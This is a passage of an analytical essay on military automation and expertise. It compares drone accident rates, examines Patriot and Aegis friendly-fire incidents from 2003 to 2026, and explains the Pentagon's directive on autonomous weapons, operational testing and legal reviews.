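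The Air Force's rate for all its drones, from all causes, was 3.58 in fiscal 2016. If 36% of those accidents involved human error, as the Pentagon's figures for the Predator suggested, the comparable rate is about 1.3. If the share was half, as Tvaryanas and Thompson found, it is about 1.8. Both are somewhat lower than the Army's rate. But the Army had only seven accidents, a number chance alone could produce if its true rate were anywhere between about one and five. The Gray Eagle was also new, and new drones crash more. The figures don't support the claim that sergeants with automatic landing were much safer than officers without it, and they only weakly support the claim that the officers were safer.

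### Why the rates are hard to compare

Even this estimate compares accidents that the services measured differently. Under the Army's rules, a destroyed drone does not count as a Class A accident unless it costs at least $2 million to replace. A Shadow cost about $325,000 in the early 2000s, so destroying one would be recorded as a Class C accident, while the loss of a Predator was always Class A. Of the 50 human-error accidents with the Shadow that Feltman and colleagues counted, only one was Class A. When Manning and colleagues wrote, the Army still recorded drone crashes as ground accidents, alongside truck accidents.

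The damage threshold for a Class A accident has also risen, from $1 million in 2004 to $2 million a decade later. It is now $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. A higher threshold can lower the accident rate, and more expensive repairs can raise it, even if safety hasn't changed.

Comparing accidents per flight hour also ignores how often each drone landed. A Predator could stay up for 24 hours and a Shadow for about five. If both flew to their limits, 100,000 flight hours would include about 4,200 landings for the Predator and 20,000 for the Shadow. Landing is one of the riskiest parts of a flight, so the Shadow would have a higher accident rate per hour even if each of its landings were just as safe. The Army's small drones also flew lower and from rougher places.

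A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones*, counted more than 400 major crashes of large American military drones since 2001, none of which had killed anyone by then. Which crashes enter the statistics therefore depends almost entirely on the cost thresholds. Several crashes came close to killing people. In 2008 an Air Force major lost control of a Predator, which headed for the tents of an American base in Afghanistan; investigators thought wind and his own aggressive turn had contributed. In 2009 an Army Shadow hit a political party's office in Mosul, and in the same month the Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers after losing control of it. Another drone collided with a C-130 transport in mid-air. A Class A rate gives no extra weight to crashes that endanger people, so it understates the risk that pilots' knowledge of airspace is meant to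 reduce.

The figures are more consistent within one service, and they improved. In 2001 the Pentagon put the accident rate of drones at 10 to 100 times that of crewed aircraft. Air Force Times (2024) reported that the Air Force's drones had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2023, about two and a half times the rate of 1.18 for its crewed aircraft. The Reaper had its best year in fiscal 2017, with four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours, or 1.4 per 100,000.

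Better parts account for some of the drop in accidents. Between about 2013 and 2016, at least seven Reapers were destroyed after their generators failed in flight. The Air Force fitted an alternator that could temporarily take over, and began buying a version with a backup generator. By fiscal 2017 the problem had disappeared from the accident summaries, according to Air Force Times. Practice helped too, since each type of drone crashed most when it was new.

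Professional habits also deserve part of the credit. The Air Force sent safety boards to investigate hard landings and lost radio links, and the head of its aviation safety division said both had become less common as a result. The Air Force inherited these boards from crewed aviation and they worked for drones, but using them is different from requiring drone operators to be qualified pilots. Over the same years, the Air Force was filling more drone pilot jobs with graduates of its new drone-only course, who had flown far less than the fighter and bomber pilots before them. If experience in crewed aircraft had been the main thing preventing accidents, the accident rate should have risen.

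Mishap rates for the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones both rose between fiscal 2019 and 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Equipment failures still caused most mishaps, but accidents involving human error had increased significantly. The Army blamed rapid growth in the number of drones and the demand for them. Its automated landing system had not changed, so automation did not protect the Army from whatever was straining its crews and leaders.

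### Automatic landing comes to the Reaper

The manufacturer announced the first automatic landing of an Air Force Reaper in September 2018, nine years after Young's order. *US Air Force Reaper UAS Performs First Automated Landing* (Ball, 2018) reported that the company expected the system to enter service in autumn 2019. Operational test pilots did not try it until February 2021, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (Rio Rosado, 2021) reports that the mountains around the airfield were the hardest part, and that crews and maintainers still needed training before anyone could use the system on operations.

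Unlike the Army's system, the Air Force's needs no radar on the ground. The crew gives the software reference points that mark the runway, then starts a planned flight path and monitors it. At first the Reaper had to taxi along the runway while the crew marked the points, so it could land itself only at an airfield it had already visited. In July 2021 the test squadron used the drone's own cameras to mark runways in New Mexico from the air. The crew controlled the aircraft by satellite from Nevada, with no crew beside the runway. The squadron also chose people who had never taken off or landed a Reaper, and their flights succeeded, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021).

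That was the closest the Air Force came to testing its old assumption. Once software did the steering, crews without the special qualification it had previously required could do the task. But they were still trained Reaper crews, and they made only a few flights.

Matwick drew on the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that culture shapes a technology when it is young and the technology shapes its users once it matures. If so, the two services' training should grow more alike as drones mature, although in 2017 Matwick saw the Air Force moving closer to its crewed-aircraft traditions. The theory has held up for landing, at least. By 2023 every student at the Reaper school was certified on the automatic system in a simulator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The Air Force still requires a human crew to monitor safety.

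The Air Force made the change mainly to do without landing crews and their equipment, not to prevent accidents. Without them, it could send 10 people with a Reaper instead of about 55 and scatter its aircraft among small airfields, where an enemy would find them harder to hit. Young's safety argument had done little to persuade the Air Force in nine years, but the prospect of a war in the Pacific persuaded it within three. That suggests the service had considered the loss of ten Predators acceptable, a judgement about budgets as much as a matter of pride.

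Accidents did not fall immediately. The drone rate of 2.91 in fiscal 2023 was the highest since 2016, though squadrons were still adopting the system and most serious accidents had little to do with landing.

The automation also created a new way to crash. In 2024 a Reaper crew in Africa started an automatic take-off, and the software ran the engine at full power. The checklist required the pilot to push the throttle lever to 100% as well, so that its setting would match the engine's power when a person took over. The pilot missed that step, so when control switched to manual, the engine dropped back to the lever's setting. The aircraft lost thrust and hit the ground beyond the end of the runway, according to the accident board's report from Air Combat Command. The Air Force valued the aircraft at $25.8 million.

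## Did expert crews make automated air defences safer

The Reaper that crashed in Africa in 2024 lost thrust as control passed from software to its pilot. Air-defence crews have worked with similar hand-overs since the 1980s, with less time to react and with friendly aircraft in range of their missiles. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to carry out every step of an interception, so armies and navies let computers sort the objects on a radar screen and recommend or begin an attack. If expertise makes automated weapons safer, the effect should be visible in these crews' safety record.

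### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

The Patriot, which the US Army fielded in 1984, is its main missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, looks back on more than 35 years of work on air-defence systems, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army. An engagement, as he describes it, has four steps:

1. The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal).
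2. The crew adds what it knows from other sources and judges whether the object is hostile and a valid target.
3. The crew or the computer commits to firing, under the rules of engagement.
4. The interceptor flies to its target, and an operator can still abort it on the way.

Crews can run the system in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds its fire until an operator authorises a launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. So if a crew hesitates or doesn't understand what is on its screen, the battery holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

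Hawley thinks the automatic mode never suited the Patriot's job. A contractor's engineer once told him that the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to shoot at. The Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where the computer can easily mistake one thing for another. Hawley's early studies found the logic unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. It also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

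That caution ended in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War and crews switched to automatic because slower modes could not respond in time. The Army was very pleased with the Patriot, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper summarising the research on people and automation and warning against relying on the automatic mode. His warning had no effect, and the Army went on to reduce both the training and the experience of its crews.

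### Two friendly jets in eleven engagements

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, recounts. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed a battery to fire on such a missile in self-defence, and the crew fired, killing both men aboard. Hawley says the crew had under ten seconds to decide. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), cites a British inquiry that put it at about a minute. In ten seconds the crew could do little more than accept or reject the computer's label, but a minute would have given them time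 to check the track with another unit.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April, interference between Patriot radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its own seeker, which picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

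The person whom commanders had added to the process set off the launch. According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because in both cases the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

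Ding counts a third incident. Two days after the Tornado incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. This brings Ding's total to three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, and probably explains why it differs from Hawley's.

The Patriot system could have been far more accurate than two errors in 11 engagements, or 18%, may suggest, because almost everything that flew near a Patriot battery in that war was friendly. If friendly aircraft came within range 10,000 times and the software mistook one in every 5,000 for a missile, it would classify them correctly 99.98% of the time and still raise two false alarms, alongside nine real ones. The crew would have to pick out the two false alarms from eleven that all looked urgent, after months in which the computer had been right.

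### What the crews had learned

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Hawley reported that the operators' lack of vigilance resulted mostly from decisions other people had made years earlier.

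The Patriot community had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". This encouraged automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to do whatever it recommends without checking. Training consisted largely of drills with known answers, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

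Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain why drills were not enough. Experts under time pressure usually recognise a pattern they have met before and recall what worked, rather than listing and comparing their options. A crew that has practised only on textbook tracks has not learned the patterns that would help it recognise a false track. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work. People they interviewed described the Patriot crews' basic certificate as a "learners permit".

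The evidence for this diagnosis is good, although it rests on only two accidents. The Army's board and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also called for better training. However, no one has tested expert and ordinary crews on the same misleading tracks and compared their mistakes. The two shootdowns also differ in how much expertise could have helped. A tactical director who knew the system thoroughly would probably have remembered that "ready" meant "fire". The crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know that the software could confuse an aircraft with an anti-radiation missile. According to a passage by Paul Scharre that Ding quotes, testers had already found this fault, but the Army had neither corrected it nor covered it in training, so the warning never reached the crew.

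### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which has operational control of the Army's large missile units, responded first. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that approval, so Hawley writes that the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they fired no more missiles either. Luckily, Iraq had stopped launching ballistic missiles. In Abbott's terms, the pilots' service had won jurisdiction over the missile crews' most important decision. Similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017.

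The Army then accepted that the system could be wrong and made its own changes. It added oversight to the chain of people who approve a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. It also tried moving the decision from the two-person launch van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, similar to the one in a Navy cruiser's control room.

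A 2006 trial tested new software written largely to fix the faults of 2003. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the required standard of performance. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the existing standard provided. Yet the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with people and training.

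Eleven years later Hawley still found the same kind of errors in trials of Patriot upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley had also become less confident that he knew what "adequately trained" would mean for someone watching a nearly autonomous system, because people are bad at watching for rare events and slow to take over when one occurs. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully autonomous. He complained that officials counted the legal requirement for "positive human control" as met if there was "a warm body" at the console. International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that such practices have quietly lowered the standard of human control that states accept.

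Hawley wanted to keep the automatic mode and have crews who know when to trust it. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed, so too little trust in the machine can also kill people.

### The Navy's Aegis crews

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, the critic of the services' reluctance to use drones, presents the Navy's Aegis crews as a more encouraging example than the Patriot crews. Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles that American cruisers and destroyers use to defend themselves and nearby ships. An Aegis captain sets what the Navy calls doctrine, the rules in the ship's computer for which tracks the system may act on and how much it may do without human approval. Under most settings, a person must act before the ship fires a missile. Under the Auto-Special setting, the ship fires on any track that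 fits the rules unless someone stops it.

Crews write and test these rules before they need them, and they rehearse moving between settings. Many of the people involved also spend much of their careers with Aegis. In Scharre's account, the Aegis automation carries out decisions the captain has already thought through, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 deferred to decisions that no one present had made.

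This is a persuasive description of good practice, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Aegis gives a captain many settings between manual and automatic, the points of influence that Hawley found lacking in the Patriot. A more skilled Patriot crew would still have had only two settings. The systems also had different jobs, since a ship's crew mostly defends its own group, while a Patriot battery operates beneath other people's air traffic.

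Some of the Navy's habits come from a disaster on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had entered Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz after reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter and decided to fire four minutes after it appeared on the radar.

Aegis correctly showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Official investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to see what they expected, which was an Iranian attack. Ding describes a further possibility, that Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, people who asked about the old number received accurate data about the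 American aircraft instead of the airliner.

The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake from the Patriot crews by firing despite accurate information in the computer. The crew already had plenty of control, and more would not have saved the airliner. Ding also cites a *Newsweek* investigation, which reported that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

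The *Vincennes* disaster is weak evidence against Scharre's argument because it came before the reforms he praises. Hawley and Mares report that, after more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that combat decisions depend mainly on how well people understand the situation, that this understanding needs deep technical knowledge, and that crews have to practise as teams on ambiguous cases. An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the Navy's last accidental shootdown before 2024 was by the *Vincennes*, 36 years earlier. American warships rarely had to fire at incoming missiles or aircraft during most of that period, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems.

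### The loss of a jet in the Red Sea

Crews were tested when the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships after October 2023. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* for Houthi cruise missiles and fired on them. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had seen it coming and accelerated.

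Much of the equipment was faulty. The identification friend-or-foe system, which sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had been failing for weeks. The datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions had also been failing for weeks, and had been down for about three hours that evening. The people on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they had no reason to suspect the label when the system marked the two jets "unknown". Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had trusted a wrong classification, the *Gettysburg*'s crew trusted equipment that had stopped supplying the information needed for a correct one.

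Investigators found that people across the carrier's group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not challenge one another, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The staff's first sign of trouble came from the group's military lawyer, who noticed that a supposed missile now appeared as a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

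The investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision and judged it wrong given the information he had. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the ship fired by itself. The Navy relieved the captain of command the following month.

The failure bears on Scharre's comparison because it happened in the community he admired. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the rest of its group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. A member of the group's staff told investigators that a joint exercise of more than two days would have helped, because no one had had time to find out what didn't work. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training first among the causes. Investigators also found the crew's proficiency deficient. The accident is consistent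 with the claim that expert crews are safer, but it shows that an organisation with a demanding training system can still send a ship into combat without the practice that system is meant to give.

The Navy's overall record may still be better than the Patriot's. By the time of the accident, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times and the *Gettysburg* had fired on two friendly jets, whereas Patriots hit two friendly jets in 11 engagements. The comparison is only suggestive, because ships did not fire in response to every Houthi attempt and there is no public figure for how many friendly aircraft passed within range in either campaign.

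### Software that its users could not change

Ding argues that accounts of such accidents start too late, because a weapon's makers have settled most of what will make it dangerous by the time a crew trains on it. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, contractors write and test the code, and users see the product near the end, when changes are expensive. He expects this to cause accidents in three ways. Confusing displays go uncorrected, developers miss hazards that only users would notice, and known faults stay in place because correcting them would mean reworking the design.

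His best source on the *Vincennes* is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and in the 1970s he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. An operator in the middle of a fight therefore had to compare altitudes taken at different times and do the calculation in their head or on paper. Jaffe says the Navy's only part in reviewing the requirements was one meeting of a few hours. Auditors also reported that the sea trials had been unrealistic. They conducted their interviews before the shootdown, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias.

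In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Its computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Soldiers who had worked in a battery under fire could have told them that crews did. Before 2003, training exercises had also exposed the weakness of the Patriot's friend-or-foe system, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley told Ding that one early control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings, but the Army still fielded it.

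Ding's other cases come from outside air defence. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls let different stations take over the steering and engines, and the crew lost track of which station had control. Sailors who used the system afterwards told the Navy that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding contrasts this with the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which Air Force programmers had built in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers repaired it within 12 hours.

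The main weakness of this explanation is that the waterfall process produced not only Aegis and the Patriot but also many weapons that have never shot down a friendly aircraft. The process alone therefore can't explain why the accidents happened when and where they did. The Kabul software is a single success in one operation, and it scheduled flights rather than firing missiles. Ding himself accepts that the false track behind the F/A-18 loss would have been hard to find during development. Jaffe is recalling an argument that he lost and that later events seemed to prove right, and people tend to remember such arguments as more clear-cut than they were.

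Ding and Hawley also agree more than their different emphases suggest. Hawley complains of the same "irreversible waterfall" in *Patriot Wars*, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley's evidence. They disagree about how much a better crew could have achieved with the equipment it had. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially, given the faulty friend-or-foe system and the shortage of time. That is plausible for the Tornado, particularly if the crew had only ten seconds. It fits the F/A-18 poorly, because the fatal order came from a misunderstanding about modes, and the *Gettysburg* even worse, because investigators found that people had the information and the time they needed.

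The *Gettysburg* case does support Ding on another point. When the Navy examined its friend-or-foe problem, it found that the fault affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reports that officials have since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that they praised contractors for how quickly they now repair software. A year of combat exposed the fault and led to its repair, whereas years of peacetime training had either not exposed it or not led anyone to fix it.

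If Ding is right, expertise matters most before a weapon is built. Jaffe was the sort of person the professions say should be consulted, but his company overruled him. His case supports the claim that operators know things engineers miss, but it also shows how little influence an operator may have when a contractor controls the design.

### The jets lost over Kuwait

Friendly fire returned to the Gulf in March 2026, during the American war with Iran. Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait late on 1 March, Washington time, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived. The official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, acting by mistake, and said that the cause was under investigation. (CENTCOM is the US command for the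 Middle East.)

Many people assumed that a Patriot was responsible for the loss. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described this as the general consensus and linked the loss to the dangers of AI in weapons, though it acknowledged that the cause might never become public. It offered no evidence that automation played a part.

Three people familiar with the first accounts told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have shot down the F-15Es, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Air Data News reported that the visible damage was consistent with a missile strike from behind, but that neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved. More than nine months into the war, Abraham's *Iran war* (2026) still called it only an apparent case of friendly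 fire. If the sources are right about the F/A-18, a pilot made the mistake, and the loss has no bearing on automatic missile batteries.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot ejected and was rescued. Fighter pilots make this kind of error too, although their training is among the longest and most expensive in any armed force. In 1994 two fighter pilots shot down a pair of US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after failures of identification and coordination. Several people could have stepped in, as in the 2024 incident at sea.

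## Who wrote the rules on testing and human control

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force changed the rules for Army missile crews while the war was still going on. Congress later made independent testing permanent policy against the Pentagon's wishes, and policy officials wrote the directive on autonomous weapons. Of the permanent rules, only those for legal review of new weapons were written mainly by the profession that carries out the reviews.

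### Congress and the test office

In the 1960s the commands that developed American weapons strongly influenced how the services tested them. In 1970 a government panel led by the insurance executive Gilbert Fitzhugh reported that operational testing was too weak to guide purchasing decisions. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, then told each service to assign operational testing to an agency separate from its developers.

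These agencies reported to the chief of their own service. Critics in Congress thought this did not make them independent enough, because the chief usually wanted the weapon and had influence over the testers' careers. The Pentagon opposed putting an outsider in charge of checking the agencies, but Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the defence authorisation act of September 1983. The first director did not start work until 1985.

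The director is a civilian, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who reports directly to the defence secretary. The director approves test plans for major programmes, can see the services' test records and send observers to their operational tests, and reports to Congress every year. But Congress left the services' own test agencies to run the trials.

The director cannot cancel a weapon, as the early case of the Sergeant York showed. The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft gun whose computer ranked targets and aimed at them. The first director, Jack Krings, a former test pilot for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, reported that the gun broke down too often and did not adequately protect friendly forces in simulated combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it for those reasons in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, but he could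 have bought it despite Krings's report.

A finding matters only if it reaches someone willing to act on it. The Army's request to release new Patriot software after the 2006 trial mostly left out its own evaluators' warning about training. The director's office exists partly to prevent such omissions, but the 2025 staff cuts left it with fewer people to do so. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* counts 272 programmes on the office's oversight list, or about six for each remaining staff member.

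### Who wrote the directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, a physicist who was then deputy defence secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. Paul Scharre, a former Ranger working as a policy official, led the group that drafted it, according to the note that introduces his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Two years after the directive, Scharre attacked the services' "hidebound cultures", so the best-known American restraint on autonomous weapons came from someone who thought the services were adopting robots too slowly.

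That helps explain the directive's form. It identifies the designs that need an extra layer of review. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that it neither bans nor permits any type of weapon.

The 2023 revision also came from a policy office. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that the changes were minor and that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

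Many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive was stricter than it was. A former official whose office handled the revision wrote in War on the Rocks that many insiders had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described an Army colonel who had said publicly that the directive required a human "in the loop", meaning a person who authorises each attack. The directive has no such requirement, but in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop".

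This confusion makes the military's restraint harder to judge. If officers held back from autonomous weapons because they thought a policy banned such weapons, their caution is little evidence of their professional judgement. But they may have believed in the ban so readily because it matched what they already thought was right.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The central rule in the Department of Defense policy is that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not define "appropriate". It sets conditions that a weapon and its users must meet:

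- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do, what the system will do by itself and what state it is in. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The service must certify that its operators know the system well enough to use judgement.

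People can meet these conditions long before a weapon fires. Suppose a commander sends a missile to search a ten-kilometre square for enemy radars for half an hour. The commander uses judgement in choosing the square, the time limit and the type of target, but nobody has to look at a particular radar before the missile hits it. Critics of the policy think that is too little control, while its defenders answer that someone who knows the area and the weapon may judge better beforehand than an operator with three seconds to look at a blurred image.

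The condition about controls closely fits the air defence accidents. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 began with a misunderstanding about modes, which clear feedback might have prevented. But Carter signed the directive when the Patriot had been in service for 28 years, too late to influence its basic design.

The directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whatever its cost and however the Pentagon buys it, so a cheap armed drone that the law on operational testing doesn't cover still has to undergo realistic tests. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After the initial operational tests, engineers must check that later software changes have not damaged its safety features. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that the service can quickly reprogram it with new data.

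The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it rules out achieving perfect safety by never firing. It gives no number for "acceptable", so officials have to decide how many unintended attacks they would accept, and they don't have to publish the answer.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that falls outside certain exemptions needs approval twice:

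1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. They ask whether it allows for human judgement, stays within set limits and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before anyone uses the weapon in operations, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the panel looks for proof. Tests must have shown how the weapon performs, crews must have adequate training, lawyers must have finished their review, and the service must have a way to notice when changing conditions make a failure more likely.

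The vice chairman is the only serving officer on the panel. The test office, the Pentagon's lawyers and the Joint Staff have representatives on a working group that supports the panel, but they do not vote. Pilots and air-defence crews have no seat of their own, but they influence the review through their services, which design the weapon, write its training and submit it for approval.

Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

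- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they attack only objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way, an exemption that the Pentagon added in 2023
- non-lethal systems that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers

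Patriot batteries and Aegis ships fit the exemption for defending bases and ships, so the automated weapons with the best-documented friendly-fire record do not need the senior review. There is a reasonable case for exempting them, since commanders need them immediately when missiles are coming, the military has decades of experience with them, and the directive's rules on testing and human judgement still apply. But in 2024 the Navy found a fleet-wide fault in the friend-or-foe equipment on its Aegis ships, which suggests that long service does not guarantee that anyone understands a system's current condition.

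The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones, and Horowitz told reporters that it doesn't cover laboratory work or early field experiments. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

The review seems to have gone unused for the directive's first decade. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 update that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The prospect of a review may have discouraged the services from proposing such weapons. They may equally have had nothing far enough along in development, or have designed their weapons to count as semi-autonomous. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

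It is also unclear what has happened since. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has obtained a little more access and should hear when the Pentagon skips the process. The enacted defence act includes a section on notification when the directive is waived, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The act also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

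### What military lawyers check

The United States began reviewing the legality of its new weapons in 1974, without a treaty that required it. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions made such reviews a duty for the countries that joined it, but the United States never joined. The services' judge advocates have done most of the reviews, and they come closer than pilots or missile crews to having written their own standard.

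Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether its design would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that users cannot direct it at a military target. For autonomous weapons, the last question matters most. A weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a city, so the answer depends on how the military intends to use it.

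The 2023 directive requires weapons that need the senior review to have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Every other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review when a service buys or modifies it.

These reviews would not have prevented the friendly-fire cases. The law of war exists mainly to protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and to limit suffering, so a missile that sometimes hits its own side's aircraft is dangerous but not necessarily illegal. Lawyers also review a weapon based on its intended use, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 got into trouble when conditions differed from the plan.

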